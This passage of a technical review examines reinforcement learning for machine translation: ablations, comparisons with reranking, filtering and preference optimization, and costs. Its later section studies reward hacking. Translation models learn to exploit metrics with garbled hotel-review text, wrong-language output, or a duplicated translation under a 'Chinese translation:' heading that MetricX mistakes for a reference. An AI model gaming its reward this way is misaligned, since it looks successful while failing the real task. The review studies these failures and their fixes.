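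Each version was trained nine times on the small German–English set. Average BLEU was 27.01 for maximum likelihood, 28.04 for the ordinary actor-critic and 28.30 with the entropy reward. The 0.26 gain over the ordinary actor-critic is small but reliable, given standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.06. When the entropy bonus applied only to the current word and the critic ignored future entropy, the average was 28.06, so the gain came from including future entropy. The study also reports a larger gain over the original actor-critic paper, 29.36 against 28.53, but 29.36 is the best of nine runs with a stronger decoder. The nine ordinary actor-critic runs differed by at most 0.13 BLEU, which suggests that the half-point gain from shaping in the 2016 ablation was more than chance.

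### The 2018 ablations on large data sets

Wu and colleagues ran the most systematic ablations of REINFORCE for translation. They used Transformers trained on about 4.5 million English–German and 24 million Chinese–English sentence pairs. They started each setting from the maximum likelihood model and averaged the scores over at least five runs. The reward was smoothed BLEU, and all models used beam search on the test set.

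| Training | English–German | English–Chinese | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 27.02 | 34.12 | 24.29 |
| REINFORCE on beam search outputs | 27.06 | 34.25 | 24.42 |
| The same, with shaping | 27.04 | 34.28 | 24.47 |
| REINFORCE on samples | 27.22 | 34.46 | 24.70 |
| The same, with shaping | 27.23 | 34.47 | 24.72 |
| Samples, shaping and a learned baseline | 27.25 | 34.43 | 24.73 |
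| Samples, shaping and the likelihood loss | 27.48 | 34.63 | 25.04 |

Sampling made the clearest difference within REINFORCE. Training on beam search outputs produced less than half the gain of training on sampled translations. Wu and colleagues attribute this to exploration, because the outputs of one beam search are usually very similar. Beam search also does not fit the mathematics of the policy gradient, which is an average over samples, because it returns only the most probable translations. Without a baseline, REINFORCE then reinforces translations that are already probable, which is close to self-training.

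Shaping added 0.01 to 0.02 points to training on samples, as expected from the cancellation argument if noise was not the main obstacle. The learned baseline made no difference. Wu and colleagues concluded that the variance was lower than expected, probably because a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few similar translations.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer later gained almost two BLEU points from a baseline under domain shift. A model working on unfamiliar text samples many poor translations, and without a baseline REINFORCE makes all of them more probable. This is compatible with the result of Wu and colleagues, who trained on the same kind of text as in pretraining, where fewer samples are bad. They also added their baseline to shaped rewards, which already act as a baseline, so they only replaced one baseline with a slightly different one. Their experiment therefore does not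 show that REINFORCE with an unshaped reward does not need a baseline.

Adding the likelihood loss raised Chinese–English by another 0.32 points, compared with the 0.43 gained from REINFORCE with shaping. Of the weights tried from 0 to 0.9, 0.3 worked best. None of these settings used likelihood alone, so the extra gain could partly come from longer likelihood training. Yehudai and colleagues tested each loss alone on German–English, and the mixture beat both.

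Wu and colleagues also tested whether the method still helps when a model can learn from monolingual text. For English sentences, they produced artificial Chinese sources by back-translation. For Chinese sentences, they let the pretrained model translate each one by beam search and used the output as a pseudo-reference. REINFORCE then rewarded samples for their BLEU against it. The table gives Chinese–English BLEU:

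| Text used | Maximum likelihood | Followed by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel text | 24.29 | 25.04 |
| Parallel and Chinese text | 25.31 | 25.60 |
| Parallel and English text | 25.24 | 25.58 |
| All three | 26.13 | 26.73 |

The additional text raised the score by 1.84 points with ordinary training, about three times the final gain of 0.60 points from reinforcement learning. The two gains were cumulative, bringing the score to 26.73. The best entry in WMT's 2017 evaluation, which combined several models, scored slightly lower at 26.40.

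Starting from the model trained on parallel text, they applied reinforcement learning to the Chinese sentences alone, using the model's own best guesses as pseudo-references. BLEU reached 25.22, slightly more than the 25.04 from parallel text with real references, even though the pseudo-references contained no human knowledge about those sentences. The new source text and the likelihood loss on the pseudo-references may each explain some of the gain. But the result fits the finding of Choshen and colleagues that small gains on familiar text do not require an informative reward.

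### Rewards from marked errors

By the 2020s, some metrics could locate errors as well as score sentences. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2026) used XCOMET to mark the errors in each sampled translation as minor, major or critical. Each correct word received a reward of 8, while a word in a minor error received 4, in a major error 2 and in a critical error 1. If XCOMET marked "little" as a minor error in "the house is little", the four words would receive 8, 8, 8 and 4. All pieces of a split word received the same reward, so XCOMET and the translation model could divide words differently.

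The main experiments used PPO, with a separate advantage for each token. Ramos and colleagues trained three models that they had first fine-tuned on parallel text: NLLB, the specialised translation model Tower and Google's general model Gemma. For comparison, they averaged the severities over the sentence and used the result as a single reward. They also ran both versions with BLEU, using shaped rewards for single tokens. The table gives scores on COMET-22, which was not a reward:

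| Model and test | BLEU, whole sentence | BLEU, per token | Severity, whole sentence | Severity, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, English–German 2018 | 87.31 | 87.15 | 87.10 | 88.27 |
| NLLB, German–English 2018 | 87.26 | 87.29 | 87.21 | 87.91 |
| NLLB, English–French talks | 86.04 | 86.00 | 86.08 | 87.17 |
| NLLB, French–English talks | 88.22 | 88.21 | 88.31 | 88.46 |
| NLLB, English–German 2024 | 65.50 | 65.49 | 65.40 | 66.43 |
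| Tower, English–German 2024 | 72.26 | 72.22 | 72.41 | 74.66 |
| Gemma, English–German 2024 | 69.96 | 70.02 | 70.39 | 71.12 |

Token-level rewards based on marked errors raised the COMET-22 score in all seven tests, by 0.15 to 2.25 points. Token-level rewards based on BLEU made almost no difference, as in 2018. COMET-22 belongs to the same family of metrics as XCOMET, so the two could share some errors. But BLEU also rose in six of the seven tests, by up to 2.3 points, when Ramos and colleagues replaced one severity score per sentence with one per token.

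Human ratings support the advantage of token rewards only on the harder test. On 200 sentences from 2018, two translators gave NLLB about the same average scores whether it had trained with token severities or with XCOMET's ordinary sentence score. On the 2024 test, which has longer passages, Tower's translations averaged 82.6 out of 100 with token rewards, 2.3 points more than with the sentence score. The advantage was larger for longer inputs, where a single score covers more words.

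On the English–French talks, training with token severities raised BLEU from 45.6 to 46.6 but lowered chrF from 67.6 to 60.1. French to English shows a similar split. This is hard to explain, because both metrics measure overlap with the same reference. Ramos and colleagues suggest that the method favours whole tokens over character-level accuracy, but a gap this wide could also come from a difference in how the scores were computed.

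The choice of numbers for the severities mattered as much as locating the errors. For English to French, ordinary fine-tuning scored 86.01 on COMET-22:

| Correct, minor, major, critical | COMET-22 |
|---|---|
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | 87.17 |
| 0, −1, −5, −25 (the usual MQM weights) | 85.97 |
| −1, −2, −4, −8 | 85.90 |
| 1, −1, −1, −1 | 85.87 |
| 25, 5, 1, 0 | 82.20 |

Only one set of weights did better than fine-tuning. Ramos and colleagues credit its gradual steps, but the weights from −1 to −8 are just as gradual and brought no gain. The successful weights also worked on the other six tests, so their gain on this one was not a fluke. But marking the errors is not enough by itself, because the gain also depends on the weights.

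The gain from finer rewards also depended on the training algorithm. For English to French, moving from one severity score per sentence to one per token added 0.17 points with REINFORCE and 1.09 with PPO. PPO trains a critic, and the 2016 ablation likewise found that shaping helped when a critic was learning from the rewards.

Ramos and colleagues used PPO, which has a critic, for the BLEU rewards as well, so the critic does not explain why BLEU failed. One likely reason is that BLEU's reward carries less information than XCOMET's. A change in BLEU shows only whether the latest word extended a match with the reference, so a synonym and a mistranslation can earn the same reward. XCOMET marks errors after processing the complete sentence, so it can treat the two differently.

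The other reason is that the two kinds of token reward have different totals. Shaped BLEU rewards add up to the sentence's BLEU score and so leave the objective unchanged, whereas severity rewards add up to a new quantity that grows with the number of words. Under the successful weights, 20 correct words receive a total reward of 160 and 25 receive 200, while an average over the sentence would be the same for both. The experiment therefore changed both the objective and the placement of the reward. Training with the sum of the severity rewards as a single sentence-level reward would separate the two effects.

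## Comparisons with other ways of using the same quality score

Besides using a score that ranks translations to compute a policy gradient, developers can use it to choose training data, choose among finished translations, or build examples for supervised training. These methods avoid the noisy policy gradient estimate, and some need no training. Reinforcement learning is worth the added difficulty only if it improves translations more than these methods do with the same score.

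### Selecting translations with the score

In data filtering, a quality estimation metric scores every sentence pair in the corpus before training. The developers then train the model on only the best pairs, using ordinary cross-entropy.

N-best reranking uses the quality score at translation time. The model produces $N$ translations of the sentence, a quality estimation metric scores each, and the system outputs the highest-scoring one. In the three-sentence example, four samples include the perfect translation B 34% of the time and are all copies of the poor translation C less than 1% of the time. If the metric gives the same scores as GLEU, reranking four samples raises the average score from 0.52 to 0.73 without changing the model.

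Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a reference-based metric $u$ but needs no reference. It lets the samples stand in for one:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y\in S}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}u(y,y_j)$$

MBR decoding scores each candidate by its average similarity to all the samples. If we draw many samples in the example, A gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.69, B gets 0.52 and C gets 0.38. MBR decoding therefore outputs A, the translation most like the model's usual output, even though B is better. Reranking can find a rare good translation, but it can also pick a rare bad one that the metric overrates. Reranking needs $N$ scores per sentence, while MBR decoding needs about $N^2$.

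### Training on selected translations

Best-of-N fine-tuning moves the selection into training. Developers sample $N$ translations of each training sentence from the model, keep the best one, and use it as the reference for cross-entropy training. If the model learned to imitate the best of four samples perfectly, it would produce B with probability 0.34 instead of 0.10. A second round with new samples would raise this to 0.81.

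Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, turned such rounds into a general method and tested it on translation. A "Grow" step generates a large set of outputs from the current model, and several "Improve" steps can then reuse that set (*Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite*, 2024). Gulcehre and colleagues reported substantial gains on automatic metrics and in human evaluation.

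The method is close to REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for the translations that the developers keep and 0 for the rest. However, it does not push down the probability of the rejected translations, and it draws each round's samples from a fixed earlier model. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) treats the second difference as the key distinction from standard reinforcement learning.

Preference optimization uses the rejected translations too. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs consisting of a better translation $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$, and minimises

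$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the better translation gains probability relative to the worse one, even if both become less probable.

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, changed this loss in two ways. They removed the starting model, which in DPO doubles memory use and processing time, and they added the cross-entropy loss on the better translation. For about 2,000 sentences in each of ten translation directions, they compared the human reference with translations by GPT-4 and by their own model, ALMA. They picked the best and worst of the three by averaging the CometKiwi and XCOMET scores. Human references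 often scored lower than the model translations. For translation into English, CometKiwi scored ALMA's version above the reference 73% of the time.

The trained model matched or surpassed GPT-4 on an average of three metrics, but two of the three had also been used to choose the training pairs. Some of what the model learned also came from GPT-4 rather than from its own samples. *CRPO* (2025) chooses pairs using the model's own probabilities as well as the difference in score, because the model has more to learn from pairs with a high loss.

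### One metric as filter, reward and reranker

In *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, Ramos and colleagues used COMET and its reference-free version, COMET-QE, to filter training data, provide rewards for reinforcement learning, and rerank candidate translations. They fine-tuned T5, a pretrained encoder-decoder model. They used COMET-QE to select 500,000 of 4.5 million English–German pairs and 300,000 of more than 40 million English–French pairs. They used PPO for reinforcement learning, and the reranking methods chose from 100 candidates per sentence.

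| Use of the score | German: BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | French: BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.04 | 84.4 | 74.7 | 31.49 | 78.6 | 66.2 |
| PPO with COMET, all data | 35.05 | 85.6 | 74.4 | 35.50 | 80.4 | 67.0 |
| Filtering | 35.45 | 85.5 | 75.9 | 35.62 | 80.5 | 68.1 |
| Filtering, PPO with COMET | 35.90 | 86.7 | 75.7 | 36.62 | 82.2 | 67.6 |
| Filtering, reranking with COMET-QE | 31.46 | 87.1 | 75.9 | 29.99 | 82.8 | 66.2 |
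| Filtering, MBR with COMET | 33.58 | 88.0 | 76.5 | 34.89 | 85.0 | 69.8 |
| Filtering, PPO and MBR with COMET | 34.92 | 88.1 | 76.9 | 35.97 | 84.4 | 69.2 |

Filtering alone did about as well as PPO alone on COMET and better on BLEURT. Randomly chosen subsets did not improve BLEU, so the benefit of filtering depended on which data was kept, not just on using less of it.

On the filtered data, PPO gave the highest BLEU and MBR decoding gave much higher COMET. Ramos and colleagues concluded that reranking methods may overfit their metric while reinforcement learning generalises better. This fits the results for reranking with COMET-QE, which lowered BLEU by four to six points and did not raise BLEURT in either language. It fits MBR decoding less well, because on these two data sets and two smaller ones, MBR decoding with COMET always raised BLEURT, whereas PPO with COMET always lowered it slightly.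 Neither BLEURT nor BLEU is conclusive, because BLEURT, like COMET, was trained on human ratings and may share some of its errors, and BLEU penalises good translations that are worded differently from the reference.

The study may also understate what reinforcement learning can do. PPO trained on beam search outputs because sampled translations scored lower. But in the 2018 ablations, REINFORCE gained less than half as much from beam search outputs as from samples.

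### The choice of loss and the need for fresh candidates

Edunov and colleagues held both the score and the source of the candidates fixed. They trained a German–English model on translated talks with five sentence-level losses, using BLEU to score 16 candidates per sentence. Each loss was combined with token-level training with label smoothing, and the results are averages over five runs:

| Sentence-level loss | BLEU |
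|---|---|
| None | 32.23 |
| Raise the best candidate's share of the set's probability | 32.68 |
| Minimise expected loss over the set (risk) | 32.84 |
| Put the best candidate ahead of the model's favourite | 32.55 |
| Put the best candidate ahead of every other candidate | 32.59 |
| Raise the best candidate's share, with extra weight on bad ones | 32.71 |

The risk loss, which is the closest to a policy gradient, scored highest, but only 0.29 points above the lowest-scoring loss. A loss that uses BLEU only to identify the best candidate achieved three quarters of the risk loss's gain. For these models, using a sentence-level score at all mattered more than the form of the loss.

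Generating new candidates during training made a clearer difference. With five candidates per sentence, the risk loss raised BLEU from 32.21 to 32.85 when the model generated new candidates at every step. When it kept the original ones, BLEU rose to 32.44, about a third of that gain. Edunov and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to tell the old candidates apart after a single update and then learn nothing more from them.

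### GRPO against fine-tuning and preference optimization

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2026) made the most closely matched recent comparison in *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation*. They translated English into Japanese, Chinese and German with two language models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). Every method used BLEURT as its score, and COMET was used only for testing. Their method, C-GRPO, rewards each sample with its average BLEURT similarity to the others in its group, which applies the MBR criterion during training. The table shows averages over the six combinations of model and language. The COMET averages for methods that use references, and all the BLEURT averages, were calculated for this report from the individual scores.

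| Use of BLEURT | Uses references | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 0.664 | 0.616 |
| None: GRPO with random rewards | no | 0.672 | 0.638 |
| Fine-tuning on MBR outputs | no | 0.682 | 0.672 |
| MBR decoding | no | 0.702 | 0.711 |
| C-GRPO | no | 0.700 | 0.719 |
| C-GRPO without division by length or standard deviation | no | 0.710 | 0.748 |
| DPO on the best and worst of 16 samples | in training | 0.715 | 0.757 |
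| GRPO | in training | 0.727 | 0.787 |
| Best sample from the untrained model | at translation time | 0.744 | 0.750 |

GRPO with references beat DPO on both metrics in all six settings. Each setting was run only once, so the individual differences are uncertain, but their agreement is good evidence that GRPO has an advantage. Some of that advantage may come from fresh data, because GRPO kept sampling new translations during training while DPO learned from fixed pairs.

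Without references, the better method depended on the model. Fine-tuning on MBR outputs gave Llama an average COMET of 0.766, better than either version of C-GRPO. It lowered Mistral's score from 0.600 to 0.577, while C-GRPO without the divisions raised it to 0.741. C-GRPO's lead over fine-tuning in the table therefore comes entirely from Mistral.

The run with random rewards is a control rarely used on language models trained for translation. Its average gain of 0.022 came almost entirely from Chinese and was about an eighth of the gain from GRPO with references. Most of the improvement from GRPO with references therefore depended on the score.

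Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Literary Translation*, compared the methods on English–Chinese literary sentences. A larger model repeatedly revised each translation and scored the versions, which produced both references for fine-tuning and about 180,000 preference pairs. Starting from the same fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, they either applied preference optimization to the pairs or trained a reward model on them and used it in GRPO. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the results out of 100:

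| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 65.74 |
| DPO | 63.39 |
| Contrastive preference optimization | 63.67 |
| GRPO, learned reward only | 64.48 |
| GRPO, BLEU only | 65.49 |
| GRPO, learned reward plus BLEU | 67.25 |

Lin and colleagues present this result as GRPO outperforming preference optimization, but the reward GRPO used also included BLEU against the revised references. When GRPO used only the reward learned from the pairs, it too scored below fine-tuning, and its lead over contrastive preference optimization shrank from 3.6 points to 0.8. The preference methods used a learning rate 100 times as high as GRPO's, which could account for some of their decline.

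The training data mattered more than the algorithm. Fine-tuning on the revised translations scored 4.7 points higher than fine-tuning on single translations by the same larger model, and GRPO then added a third as much. In *Mending the Holes*, best-of-N fine-tuning also produced much of the improvement, raising spBLEU from 17.27 to 18.82, while GRPO with the same reward reached 19.49.

### Costs

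Training takes a fixed amount of computing time however often people use the model, whereas reranking adds time to every translation. On one graphics processor, Ramos and colleagues needed 288 minutes for PPO on the filtered English–German data. The trained model then translated 2,999 test sentences in 5 minutes, while MBR decoding took 212. PPO therefore takes less total time than MBR decoding after about 4,200 sentences, and on their other data sets after 5,400 to 7,000. For summarization, Ichihara and colleagues estimated a break-even point of about 1,300 inputs, with MBR decoding that needed 32 generations and 1,024 comparisons per input. A busy translation service reaches these numbers quickly, but reranking may take less time overall for a single book or a model that is replaced often.

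Generating new samples is the slowest part of training. Edunov and colleagues processed data 26 times as fast when they used fixed candidates instead of generating new ones. Fixed data can also be reused to train several models. Lin and colleagues put the cost of generating theirs at $168, compared with an estimated $318 for the judge's scores in one run of DeepTrans. Methods that use fixed data are simpler to run but not reliably more stable, as shown by the declines with DPO and with fine-tuning on MBR outputs.

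### Combined gains and the reordering claim

In experiments by Ramos and colleagues, the gains from filtering and PPO were roughly additive. For English to German, filtering alone raised COMET by 1.1 points, PPO alone by 1.2 and the two together by 2.3. For English to French, the gains were 1.9, 1.8 and 3.6.

The gains from PPO and MBR decoding overlapped. On the filtered German data, PPO alone raised COMET by 1.2 points and MBR decoding alone by 2.5, but the two together raised it by only 2.6. On the other three data sets, the combination scored lower on COMET than MBR decoding alone, but higher on BLEU.

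This overlap would be expected if reinforcement learning mainly reorders translations that already have a high probability under the model. Both methods would then rely on the same good samples, and training would leave reranking with less varied samples to choose from. Ichihara and colleagues found that the samples' scores varied less as training went on. Their BLEURT results are also consistent with this explanation, because the best of the untrained model's samples scored higher on average than the single output of the model trained with GRPO. COMET gave the opposite order, so some of the selected samples' advantage may be due to error in BLEURT.

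But each training update changes what the model samples next, so training does more than reorder a fixed list. In the example, B rises from 0.10 to 0.34 and then to 0.81. Edunov and colleagues lost most of their gain when they froze the candidates. The model can also improve without sampling whole translations better than its current best. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, sampling from the model before GRPO training, at the training temperature, gave a chrF++ of 30.0 for Basque, compared with 47.6 for beam search. GRPO trained on such samples and still finished 2.9 points above the beam search score.

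## Probing the metrics: how translation rewards are exploited

A metric's score for a translation reflects both the translation's quality and the metric's error, and training on the score can increase either one. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises because of the error. For example, one judge gave high scores to English output regardless of the target language.

A rare error is enough to cause this. Suppose one sample in a thousand is an output D, which is worthless but gets a higher score than any real translation. A comparison with human ratings would hardly reveal the problem, because D would almost never be in the test set. Now apply best-of-N fine-tuning with eight samples, and assume that the model imitates the selected outputs perfectly. D wins whenever it is among the eight, so its probability after $n$ rounds is

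$$1-0.999^{\,8^n}$$

This is 0.8% after one round, 6% after two, 40% after three and 98% after four, and the average score rises each round. Policy gradients can also start slowly and then accelerate, because the gradient on an output's logit is its probability times its advantage.

The reward curve looks normal even when a model is exploiting the metric, so researchers need a second measure to detect the exploitation. Usually, the trained metric keeps rising while an unrelated metric or human rating falls. A drop of a few BLEU points is weak evidence, because freer wording also lowers BLEU. Researchers can usually tell whether the model is exploiting the metric by reading its outputs.

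### Sentences that score well against any reference

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used minimum risk training to search for such errors. They trained Transformers by maximum likelihood to translate between English and German, Chinese or Finnish. They then fine-tuned each model on one metric at a time, with 12 beam search candidates per sentence, and tracked the other metrics.

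The table shows the relative changes in score for English to German when the metric used for training was at its peak. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative. BERTScore compares the word vectors of a translation and its reference. BARTScore uses the probability a language model assigns to one text given another. UniTE is a learned metric similar to COMET.

| Metric used for training | Its own change | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET |
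|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | +1.7% | +13% |
| UniTE, reference only | +19% | −32% | −0.4% | +2.7% |
| UniTE, source and reference | +22% | −39% | −2.4% | −4.3% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | +15% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −80% | −574% |

Training on BLEURT or BARTScore ruined the model's translations. After training on BLEURT, the model translated 1,075 of the 3,003 test sentences as one of two almost identical German passages, both garbled praise for a hotel's location and staff. BLEURT compares a translation only with the reference, yet one of these passages scored 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." Training on BARTScore for German-to-English translation produced long repetitions of "Mallorca!".

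Yan and colleagues found many similar hotel reviews in the translation training data, which would make such sentences easy for the model to produce. They suggest that BLEURT overrates these reviews because its training data came from related text. This explanation is plausible but untested, since they did not retrain BLEURT without the reviews. They attribute BARTScore's problem to its design, because a metric based on a language model's probabilities gives higher scores to text that is easy to generate, including repetition.

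The problem with BLEURT also depended on the translation direction. For translation into English, training on BLEURT raised COMET and UniTE scores for all three language pairs. A metric that works well as a reward in one direction may therefore fail in another.

COMET and UniTE did not cause a collapse, but this is weak evidence that they are safe, because training on beam search candidates explores few unusual outputs. Yan and colleagues also point out that comparing metrics cannot reveal an error that all of them share.

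Mixing in the likelihood loss prevented the collapse with BLEURT, and worked best when that loss made up 40% to 60% of the total. Combining BLEURT with BERTScore or COMET also prevented it. The entropy of the output frequencies, which had fallen to 6.58 bits with BLEURT alone, returned to 11.55. This is the maximum for 3,003 sentences, so practically every translation was different. A mixed reward helps when an output that one metric overrates scores badly on the other.

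### Over-optimisation of quality estimation

*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024; not the R1-T1 team) studied the same problem with rewards that need no reference translation. It used best-of-N fine-tuning with eight samples per sentence, so the experiment tests the reward rather than policy gradients.

The quality estimate scored two faulty translations of a Chinese sentence higher than the correct one. The correct English translation, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", scored 2.84, while a version that added five pieces of advice about drinking scored 5.60 and a translation into German scored 4.58. Such errors were uncommon early in training but could increase sharply later.

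The remedy was a rule that checks each candidate's length and language:

$$r^{+}(x,y)=\begin{cases}r(x,y)-P & \text{if } |y|/|x| \text{ is outside } [L,U] \text{ or the language is wrong}\\ r(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $L$ and $U$ are the limits on the length ratio and $P$ is the penalty. He and colleagues made $P$ infinite, which excludes a penalized candidate because their method trains only on the best one. GRPO needs a finite penalty, since one infinite reward would make the group's mean infinite.

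They tested the rule on Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and NLLB-200 (1.3 billion). The high-resource setting covered English with Chinese and German, and the low-resource setting covered Ukrainian with English and Czech. The next table gives average BLEURT and COMET scores with the quality estimator COMET-QE-DA as the reward:

| Model and setting | Before | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
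| Llama 2, high-resource | 67.6 / 81.0 | 69.7 / 82.8 | 70.3 / 83.1 |
| NLLB, high-resource | 61.2 / 76.5 | 61.7 / 77.8 | 63.1 / 78.2 |
| Llama 2, low-resource | 58.6 / 74.3 | 69.6 / 82.6 | 69.5 / 82.6 |
| NLLB, low-resource | 59.4 / 71.2 | 41.4 / 73.6 | 65.9 / 79.3 |

In the last row, training without the rule lowered BLEURT by 18 points because many outputs were in the wrong language. COMET rose by 2.4 points, even though it uses the reference translation. He and colleagues suggest that COMET and the quality estimator both fail to penalize this error adequately.

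The rule made little difference to Llama 2 in the low-resource setting, so it seems to do little harm when it isn't needed. The reported scores come from the checkpoints that did best on development data. During training without the rule, however, the reward rose while BLEURT fell in three of these four settings.

Professional translators judged the rule-trained Llama 2 model's output at least as good as the original model's in 92.5% of cases for English to Chinese and 87.3% for Chinese to English. These figures include ties, so they show that the training rarely made translations worse but don't show how often it made them better.

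A rule can only catch errors its designers anticipated. He and colleagues acknowledge that their rule misses hallucinations and that language identification is unreliable for languages with very little text. The hotel passage from BLEURT would also pass the language check, and it would pass the length check if the source sentence was long enough.

### Closing the holes in MetricX

*Mending the Holes*, published in July 2026, found similar failures in newer metrics and with GRPO. Its method, WALAR, uses MetricX-24 as a quality estimator. In one example, the model should have translated a French sentence into German. On a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect, an Italian translation scored −0.35, a French paraphrase scored −0.37, and a German version with an invented ending scored −0.29. Other outputs left out part of the source.

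A language model of only 0.5 billion parameters learned to exploit MetricX by writing its translation, adding the heading "Chinese translation:" and writing the translation again. MetricX can work with or without a reference, and receives all its inputs joined into one text. According to *Mending the Holes*, it therefore treated the second copy as a reference identical to the translation and returned a high score. The small model did this in every output, but the 8-billion-parameter models did not.

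WALAR adds a language check and a word-alignment score to the quality estimate:

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}-25 & \text{if the language is wrong}\\ r_{\text{qe}}(x,y)+20\,r_{\text{wa}}(x,y') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_{\text{qe}}$ is the MetricX score, $r_{\text{wa}}$ is the word-alignment score, and $y'$ is the translation after a program has masked any passages in another language.

To align the words, a multilingual network turns every source and target word into a vector. The program pairs words whose vectors are similar enough in both directions. Precision $P$ is the number of pairs divided by the length of the translation, recall $R$ is the number of pairs divided by the length of the source, and the score is

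$$r_{\text{wa}}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the source has ten words. A ten-word translation with nine aligned pairs scores 0.9, which adds 18 points to the reward. If the model appends ten invented words, precision falls to 0.45 and the term adds only 12 points. This 6-point loss is slightly more than the 5-point penalty for a major error on the human rating scale that MetricX follows. Omitting half the sentence reduces the reward by a similar amount, since the term adds 13.3 points for a five-word translation with every word aligned.

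Rewarding word alignment creates a new weakness, because a source word copied into the translation aligns perfectly with itself. In early experiments, this could produce output that mixed two languages, which the language identifier often failed to detect. The masking step is meant to prevent this. The alignment term may also penalise good free translations, since idioms often have no word-for-word counterpart.

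The next table shows what each part of the reward contributed to training LLaMAX3, an 8-billion-parameter language model built for translation. The last two columns cover translation out of seven test languages. spBLEU is BLEU computed on word pieces from a fixed multilingual tokenizer. Any output in the wrong language receives the minimum xCOMET score.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length (tokens) | spBLEU | xCOMET |
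|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.67% | 83 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX only | 92.43% | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| All three parts | 4.44% | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

With MetricX alone, almost all output was in the wrong language. The language check fixed that, and xCOMET rose by 5 points, but spBLEU fell by more than 3. Word alignment then raised spBLEU to 18.11 but lowered xCOMET by 0.6 points.

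*Mending the Holes* attributes the low spBLEU without word alignment to added content, since the references average only 62 tokens. But the untrained model's outputs were even longer and had a higher spBLEU, so average length alone can't explain the low score.

The weight of 20 came from tests on validation data, with averages over translation into and out of the seven languages:

| Weight of word alignment | spBLEU | MetricX | xCOMET |
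|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | −4.38 | 73.58 |
| 5 | 18.32 | −4.82 | 73.99 |
| 10 | 19.21 | −5.17 | 73.44 |
| 15 | 19.55 | −5.15 | 72.85 |
| 20 | 19.71 | −5.27 | 72.53 |
| 25 | 16.66 | −5.35 | 71.09 |

A weight of 5 achieved 80% of the best spBLEU gain and the highest xCOMET score. The researchers chose 20 because they trusted spBLEU more than learned metrics that training might have inflated. This was reasonable, but no human ratings compare the weights. The sharp drop at 25, which the paper doesn't explain, suggests that the method needs careful tuning.

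The complete reward raised LLaMAX3's average score across 1,414 language directions from 57.3 to 67.0 out of 100, with the language model Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. spBLEU rose by 2.2 points when training started from LLaMAX3, 1.0 from Google's TranslateGemma and 0.5 from Qwen3. Some of the gain came from producing more outputs in the correct language. For translation into Swahili, LLaMAX3's share of such outputs rose from 83% to almost 100%.

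Native speakers also compared the trained and original LLaMAX3 without knowing which was which. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model in 42% of cases, called 34% ties and preferred the original in 24%. For English to Kannada, the shares were 51%, 39% and 10%. This is good evidence of improvement for two less common language pairs, although the paper does not report how many sentences the speakers compared.

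### Limiting drift and retraining the reward model

Rules and extra terms repair known errors. A KL penalty is meant to guard against unknown ones by keeping the policy close to its starting point, but the run with MetricX alone collapsed despite a penalty weight of 0.01.

A short calculation shows why a small weight offers little protection. If training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, and GRPO's rescaling of the rewards is left out, the best policy is proportional to

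$$p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

If a bad output scores 0.2 higher than a good one, its odds against the good one rise by a factor of $e^{20}$, or almost 500 million, with $\beta=0.01$. With $\beta=0.5$, the factor is only about 1.5, but a good translation that scores 0.2 higher than a bad one gains just as little.

In *Diversity-Aware Literary Machine Translation with Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör (2026) experimented with literary translation from English to Turkish, raising the penalty weight $\beta$ from 0 to 0.5. BLEU improved slightly at 0.1, from 9.04 to 9.41, but COMET and BLEURT fell steadily as the penalty grew. The fall in COMET only confirms that the penalty restricted training, because COMET was part of the reward. But BLEURT was not part of the reward, so its fall suggests that the penalty also prevented some real improvement.

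Another approach is to update the reward model as the policy changes, as *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does for translating colloquial Chinese video subtitles into English. The team first trained a reward model to prefer GPT-4o's translations to those of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which it did 99.5% of the time. When they used this reward model in GRPO to train Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5 learned to add content that was not in the source. The reward kept rising, but GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated Qwen2.5's translations as closer to its own at first and then further away.

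The high accuracy was misleading because the reward model had only learned to distinguish two particular translators, which it could do partly by their style. GRPO instead requires ranking several translations by the same model. As training changed that model, its outputs also became less like the reward model's training examples.

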